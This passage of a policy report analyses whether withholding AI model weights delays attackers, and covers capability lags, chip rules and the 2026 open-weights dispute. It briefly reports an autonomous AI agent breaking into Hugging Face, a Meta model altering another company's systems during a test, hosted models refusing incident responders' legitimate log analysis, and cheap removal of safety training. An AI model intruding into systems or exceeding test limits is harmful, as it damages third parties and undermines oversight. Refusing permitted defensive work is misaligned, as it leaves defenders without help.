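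Such a law would answer much of the major questions objection, and the right to sue would be one of the four safeguards. But in mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. Developers could not yet tell whether "release" would include posting weights, how quickly officials would have to decide, or who would have to prove that a model was dangerous.

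## Who is delayed when weights are withheld?

If Congress let officials block the release of an AI model, the law would delay only people who had no substitute, meaning another model or method that gives them a comparable capability. An attacker who can download an equally good Chinese model loses nothing when an American company keeps its weights private. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers and defenders separately because they wait different lengths of time for a substitute.

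### Who can find a substitute?

Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and well-funded criminal groups, have the most options when weights are withheld. They can steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Some states can also train their own model. Keeping weights private slows these adversaries and raises their expenses, but it does not block their access to capable models.

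Withholding weights works best against opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a powerful model if it were free and easy to get but would not steal one or train their own. If the weights are published, the model's built-in refusals may still deter some of these attackers, although skilled users can remove the refusals.

Defenders include hospital IT departments and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. They can't steal a model, and many are too small to get onto a developer's list of approved partners. Hosted models can also reject requests from paying customers. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models rejected the requests because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff completed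 the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own servers.

OpenAI later found that the attack came mainly from one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The attacker therefore had fewer restrictions than the people responding to the attack. This is only one incident, and Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models, while having a vetted self-hosted model ready for work that hosted models reject.

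### How much release adds for each group

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). If the developer publishes the weights immediately, everyone has the capability from the start. At year *t*, release therefore adds e^(−λt) of the full capability, the chance that the group would otherwise still be waiting.

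With Commey's illustrative rates, and assuming that the capability is equally useful to everyone, the figures after one year are:

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of having a substitute | Share of the capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0 | Nearly 100% |

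Releasing weights helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. But it helps each opportunist about twice as much as it helps each defender. Whether release does more good than harm depends largely on how many opportunists there are and how much damage they can do.

The comparison between defenders and sophisticated adversaries can also reverse. After one year, release would add more to the adversaries if they got more than about 1.3 times as much use out of the model as defenders did, or if defenders were quicker to find substitutes. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries.

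### Why the calculation favours no single policy

Commey then compares four policies, counting their wider benefits and any irreversible harm. The developer can keep the model hosted, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. With the illustrative figures, giving defenders a head start of 1.72 years is the best policy, narrowly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

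To see how much the result depended on the figures, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, hosting alone in 18.3 percent and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These are shares of the combinations tested, not the chances that each policy is right. The share for hosting alone rose to 32.3 percent when Commey let the inputs vary more widely and fell to 7.7 percent when they varied less. The level of opportunistic misuse made a particularly large difference. Hosting alone came out best in 2.5 percent of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2 percent in the highest.

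Nobody has measured how quickly real groups find substitutes, or how much harm opportunists would do. The calculation also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless and, in its basic version, that people can use published weights immediately. But Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, so a small hospital could download the weights and be unable to use them.

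The least realistic assumption is that each group finds substitutes independently. One foreign release of a comparable model gives spies, hospitals and opportunists the same file on the same day. If such releases come within months, opportunists wait much less time than a near-zero rate of finding substitutes implies, and withholding one model protects against them only until the next such release.

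### How far do open-weight models trail?

Researchers estimate this wait by finding when closed models first reached the level of the best open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used this index to calculate the average wait for the first five months of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index to date individual releases.

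Two other measurements cover cyberattack skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). In October, Lee and Barry (2026) used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index for *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
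|---|---|---|
| General capability, Edwards and Emberson | The best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter test |
| General capability, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Cyber, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's two figures differ because the lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. No better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In June 2026, Dborin wrote in *Prediction* that the gap would close completely on 3 December, the day of Raschka's measurement, if the trend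 on one index continued. An average over 18 benchmarks showed no such trend.

Edwards and Emberson estimate that open-weight models take four months to catch up with closed ones if catching up only means being statistically hard to distinguish from the older closed model, and six months if it means having a higher estimated score.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tasks. On 70 short hacking exercises, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. It did worse on simulated attacks that require a long series of steps. In one, a 32-step attack across a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the results from these simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

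Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can differ widely depending on the benchmarks used. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, 71 days behind, level with a closed model from mid-May. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that used other benchmarks, found that no open-weight model matched it until DeepSeek V3 in December, more than seven months later.

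Public benchmarks may also overstate the performance of open-weight models, since developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. None of these measurements includes unreleased closed models, so the gap with the strongest models inside the laboratories is probably larger.

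For dangerous capabilities, the cyber figures are more relevant than the general ones. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Lee and Barry's slightly longer lag in October does not show that the gap widened again, because they used different tests. Closed models had also improved by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between two closed models released in March and April, while the leading closed models scored 171. They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. This report has no comparable figures for biology, and AISI says that its results cannot be extended to other fields.

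How long an attacker is delayed depends on the computing power they can use as well as the lag between releases. A state can run a very large model as soon as the weights appear. An opportunist may have to wait for a smaller model, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the leading ones within a year. An opportunist who rents computing power doesn't have to wait that long. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable on these attacks.

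### Leaks, theft and distillation

An attacker doesn't have to wait for a foreign release if the original weights leak. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced the language model LLaMA and offered its weights to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. On 3 March, someone leaked them to the public. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). In July, it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

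Meta's approval process delayed the public by seven days. Every approved applicant could copy the file, and a single leak was enough to make it public. A developer that only hosts its model avoids this risk, but it still has to keep out thieves and watch its own staff. Successful thefts are hard to count because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to disclose them. Even if the unconfirmed report that a China-linked group had access to Mythos is true, it does not show that anyone took the weights.

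Distillation requires only the model's answers, so keeping the weights private does not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that distillation works when it released six smaller models made this way alongside its R1 model in January 2025. The disputes of 2026 were about distilling another company's model without permission, and Anthropic was among those accusing Chinese laboratories of it.

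It is much less clear how much of the short lag distillation explains. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for that model's results is that its developer, Z.ai, is very good at its work. The company was founded in 2019 and has been building language models for longer than almost any other company. That experience doesn't rule out distillation, and a skilled team would probably gain more from training on another model's answers.

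What a government could achieve depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on American models' answers. If they rely on them heavily, American companies could lengthen the lag by finding and blocking customers who collect answers on a large scale. Such limits would slow Chinese developers very little if they rely mainly on their own research.

### Does restriction backfire?

Gomes (2026) goes further in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that restricting open-weight models may make the world less safe. People who lose access and have no supervised alternative will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules, where nobody can see what they are doing. Countries with few AI chips would suffer most, because they cannot train a leading model themselves. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs.

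This is a plausible account of what some users would do, but little of the evidence concerns weights. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that buyers evade chip controls. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those employees were breaking their employers' rules on public tools, not looking for weights that a government had withheld. Neither example shows that the restriction did more harm than no restriction would have done.

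Gomes's argument about safeguards has a similar gap. Researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents, and did so with both a closed model and an open one. Closed models are therefore vulnerable if the provider lets customers fine-tune them. But the provider can stop offering fine-tuning, while a developer can't prevent others from fine-tuning weights it has already published.

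A restriction would clearly backfire if sophisticated adversaries already had a substitute, opportunists were few or harmless, and defenders were left without a good model. The Hugging Face incident briefly came close to this, though the cause was the safeguards on hosted models rather than a ban on publishing weights. A provider could reduce the problem by letting verified incident responders use a less restricted version.

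AISI sees the lag as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Z.ai similarly gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Commey's calculation shows how much the benefit of a delay depends on the defenders' speed. Suppose the developer will publish the weights in six months, and sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at the illustrative rate of 0.95 a year. Defenders who need five months on average to put protection in place have about a 60 percent chance of finishing before the adversaries find a substitute or the developer publishes. For defenders who need two years, the chance is about 18 percent. The same delay could therefore help a large software company much more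 than a hospital.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both sides of this dispute. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Fixing a flaw also doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's code before they send users the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If defenders use a head start to write fixes but deliver them slowly, attackers may learn of the flaws from the published fixes before users are protected.

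The months after April 2026 are a rough test of how useful delay is. Anthropic announced Mythos that month but kept its weights private, and some commentators warned of disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert (2026) argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an open release in April would have been more or less fine, since GLM-5.3 later reached a similar level and little seemed to change. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but was less sure that "fine" was the right word.

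One weakness of the comparison is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had had months to prepare. If they used that time well, the delay partly explains why the damage afterwards was limited, and an open release in April could have gone worse. If they did not, Lambert's original view looks stronger. Finding out would require records of which flaws defenders fixed in those months and how many users had installed the fixes by the time GLM-5.3's weights were public.

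## Where could a government still limit the spread of dangerous weights?

Defenders gain time to fix their systems only if someone can withhold a dangerous model. Earlier controls worked best when a technology required a scarce input or long practice, when few people had it, or when every capable supplier agreed to withhold it. Model weights only partly meet each of these conditions, and they meet them far better before publication than after.

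### How weights compare with uranium and centrifuges

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Like enriched uranium, weights are hard to produce without scarce equipment, but anyone who holds them can copy them freely. Chip controls can therefore reduce how many organisations produce strong models, but they do much less to limit how many use them.

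Developers also need experience that they seldom write down, but someone who receives the finished file doesn't need it. How much skill a user still needs depends on the kind of harm. Making a pathogen requires laboratory work, but software can carry out much of a cyberattack. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China (2026) describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks within a few days last autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for probing computer security, powered by a DeepSeek model.

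Only a few companies hold the weights of the strongest closed models, and each has commercial reasons to keep them secret. This gives a government a better starting point than it had in the bird flu dispute, in which both teams wanted to publish. But these motives don't apply across the industry. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, explains that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights.

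There is no agreement among suppliers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists seven leading developers in China alone. If each could build the same dangerous model and independently had a 90 percent chance of withholding it, the chance that all seven would withhold it would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. A single breach would also do more damage than in the uranium trade, because posted weights are permanently available to everyone, while a uranium supplier could sell only what it had produced and could later cut off the customer.

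Governments can still intervene at several points, but each affects different people.

| Point of control | What it can stop | Whom it binds | Ways round it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Copying of private weights | The developer | Skilled state hackers, insiders | Weak, since victims seldom disclose thefts |
| Testing before publication | Release of models that fail | Developers within reach of the law | Publishing from another country | None yet for open weights |
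| Early access for defenders | Attacks on flaws that defenders fix in time | The developer and chosen partners | Leaks, rival releases | Suggestive |
| Filtering of training data | Some dangerous skills | The developer | Training on the missing material | Weak for cyberattacks |
| Chip and remote-computing rules | Training of large rival models | Chip sellers, data centres | Smuggling, hidden ownership, distillation | Moderate that they limit computing, mixed on the resulting models |
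| Limits on hosting and cloud service | Easy downloads, rented computing | Websites, cloud companies | Foreign hosts, private copies | Untested for weights |
| Limits on procurement and business use | Reliance on particular models | Contractors, law-abiding firms | Renamed versions | Little on attackers |

### Before release

Developers that keep their weights private have to protect them from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security. A developer at the first level can stop amateurs. At the second level it can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and at the third it can stop organised criminals and dishonest insiders. The fourth level should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth should withstand those states' top-priority operations.

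Developers spend heavily on protecting model weights, as CNAS (2024) noted, but they don't all aim for the highest levels of security. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had more than 100 security controls for its weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, an idea that also appeared in the withdrawn US rule. A company can have strong security by commercial standards and still be exposed to a foreign intelligence service. A government could set a higher standard and share what its agencies know about attackers.

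A test before publication is the last chance to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that no common standard existed, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They proposed tiers of openness, in which a developer gives wider access only after showing that it can manage the risks.

The US government's voluntary review of AI risks has apparently left out open-weight models, which nobody can recall once their weights are published. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, an outside contractor's mistake let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thinks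 it makes no sense to test that version less strictly than a hosted one.

Testers can remove an open-weight model's refusals and then measure what the model can do. This is a better answer to critics who say it is pointless to check safeguards that anyone can strip out than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models. The result would be only a lower limit on what the model can do, because users may later improve it with better tools or further training. A developer could also avoid the test by publishing from a country that doesn't require one.

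A developer that waits for test results can let defenders use the model in the meantime, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's approved partners therefore had a head start of about five months, but organisations outside the programme benefited only if a partner fixed software they used.

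A developer can also try to keep dangerous skills out of the weights by removing material from the training data. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

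The likely reason is that finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing good software, and Moonshot wanted its model to keep that skill. Filtering may work better in biology, where ordinary users rarely need the most dangerous methods. But someone who has the missing material can still train the published weights on it. Filtering adds work for that person, but it mainly protects against people who lack the material or the skill to train on it.

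### Computing power

Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips could still rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted these rentals, ended the AI Diffusion Rule, and deleted its control-list entry for weights, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore has no general export-control entry for the weights of advanced models, but it has detailed rules for the chips used to produce them.

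Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A Singaporean company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. The duty continues after delivery, so an operator in Malaysia that originally served local customers needs a licence before it supplies that much computing power to Chinese companies. Operators that already did so when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

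The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, all 760 would take more than ten years to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A large model that uses few of its weights at a time might need only 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same chips about seven and a half months. The threshold would therefore block the largest training runs but allow smaller ones, including some distillation.

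The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one. A customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unlinked operators, though splitting a large training run between them would be slow and difficult. Customers could also hide who owns them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security requires sellers and operators to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The bureau exempts systems that online shops and social media use to recommend products or posts. Since a customer could use the same chips to train a language model, an operator would have to check what the customer was doing with them.

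The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller files reports. The control therefore covers countries that smugglers might move chips through, as well as final users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security may find its rule on remote access difficult to enforce because other officials designed the thresholds and exemptions. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule that it had not written.

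It is too early to tell whether the rule works, and evidence from earlier chip controls is mixed. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that Chinese developers build models with smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not prevent DeepSeek from developing highly competitive models. Chinese companies partly made up for the shortage with more efficient methods.

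Anthropic, which supports chip controls, argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. That can be true even if the controls failed to stop DeepSeek, because Chinese models can keep improving while remaining behind American ones. But a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world, and chip controls may preserve an American lead of several months while the weights that anyone can download keep getting more capable.

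### After release

Once a developer has published weights, a government can still act against the companies that distribute and run them. MacCarthy argues that most people would get a dangerous model from a website such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All four companies are subject to American law. After a ban, copies of the model would still circulate illicitly, but ordinary users would have trouble finding them.

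Such a ban would probably stop some opportunists, especially if the model needed dozens of chips. It would do little to stop someone who had a copy and either their own servers or an account with a foreign cloud company. Domestic cloud companies would also have to recognise the file. They can identify an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, but changing even one weight produces a different hash. Luong reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Cloud companies could look for models that behave like the original, but this would be less certain and more intrusive than comparing hashes.

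Congress and federal agencies have more direct control over what the government buys. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want software suppliers to list the models in their products in an "AI bill of materials". A hospital could then find out whether its scheduling software contained a renamed Qwen model.

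These measures suit the chairmen's main concern, that American companies will come to depend on Chinese technology. The chairmen compare the problem to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. But a procurement rule would not have stopped the attacker in South Korea. Anthropic likewise argues that banning Chinese models from American businesses would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

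Sanctions are even less suitable. Airbnb runs modified Qwen models on servers in the United States, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The company had not paid a Chinese developer, so a ban on payments would not have affected it.

The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which mainly restricts what people may send to listed foreign organisations. Experience suggests that this would not have stopped American companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that it effectively would have. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face used one of its models to investigate the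 July 2026 break-in.

### The dispute over open weights

Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off the dispute in July 2026 by approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Technology companies responded with an open letter on 24 July. Fortune (2026) said Nvidia and Microsoft led it, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credited Microsoft with shepherding it.

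By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, had signed the letter, which is online as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and because many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". They distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction, and would address the latter through targeted laws and contracts.

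Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported. A few days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as sharing a position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and instead supported tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

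Both sides oppose a ban and want action against unlawful distillation, so they agree on more than the publicity suggested. They mainly disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and is particularly worried about biology. A model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine could take years. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Each side may be right about its own example, which is a reason to test for each danger separately.

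Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and David Sacks, the Trump administration adviser, has warned that scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. Many signatories sell the chips, servers or software that people use to run open models. These interests are a reason to prefer tests by people with no stake in the answer, though they do not show that either argument is wrong.

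Other proposals combine limits with support for American open-weight models:

- CNAS opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, and wants the government to weaken Chinese developers directly. An assessment could warn companies quickly, but it would arrive after people had downloaded the file.
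- In Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Gupta, Fuller and Speer suggest a trade. Laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would create a test before publication, but only for laboratories that wanted the protection.
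- The House chairmen want a national programme to build American open-weight models, because they found no American alternative that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

All three would give companies a reason to move away from Chinese models. None would deprive an attacker of weights that are already public.

Lawyers have focused on what the government could enforce. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a ban, and how a ban would affect countries that want to control their own technology. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) favours dropping export controls that have failed,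 and argues that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to act. Relying on these companies would cover hosted versions of an open model, but not private copies.

### Could Washington and Beijing agree?

If the United States alone stopped its companies from publishing model weights, attackers could wait for a Chinese release. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot train a leading model themselves. Just Security published an argument that they would build on Chinese models instead, so the restriction would reduce American influence without slowing China. Likewise, if China alone stopped its laboratories from publishing weights, American or European developers could take their users.

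China also has commercial reasons to keep publishing model weights. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds help leading developers bear heavy losses. But the incentives may be changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the October draft controls could require permission for certain releases.

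In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". These statements set no limit on publishing weights.

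MacCarthy thinks a narrow agreement between the United States and China on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control is feasible, since they already cooperate against online child abuse and scam centres. He would make safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States. This would give Washington little leverage over developers that don't charge their American users, but more if Chinese companies began to charge them. Amodei also thinks tests must be global to be effective, and that China may cooperate on biological weapons because they would endanger it too.

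An agreement to delay publication would be easier to monitor in one respect than an agreement on centrifuges, because everyone can see a public release within hours, whereas a government can hide a centrifuge plant in an ordinary building. Each side could still secretly pass weights to an ally or blame a release on an unknown thief. Both governments would also need to agree on which test results justified a delay and how long it should last, and each might suspect the other of exaggerating a danger to hold back a competitor.

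Both governments would give up less under such an agreement than under a limit on building powerful models, because their armed forces could still use the withheld models and keep any military advantage. The agreement would therefore not address Amodei's greater fear, that an authoritarian government might train a superior model in secret. It also would not bind developers elsewhere, such as the French company Mistral, so other governments would have to join before their companies became able to publish comparable weights.
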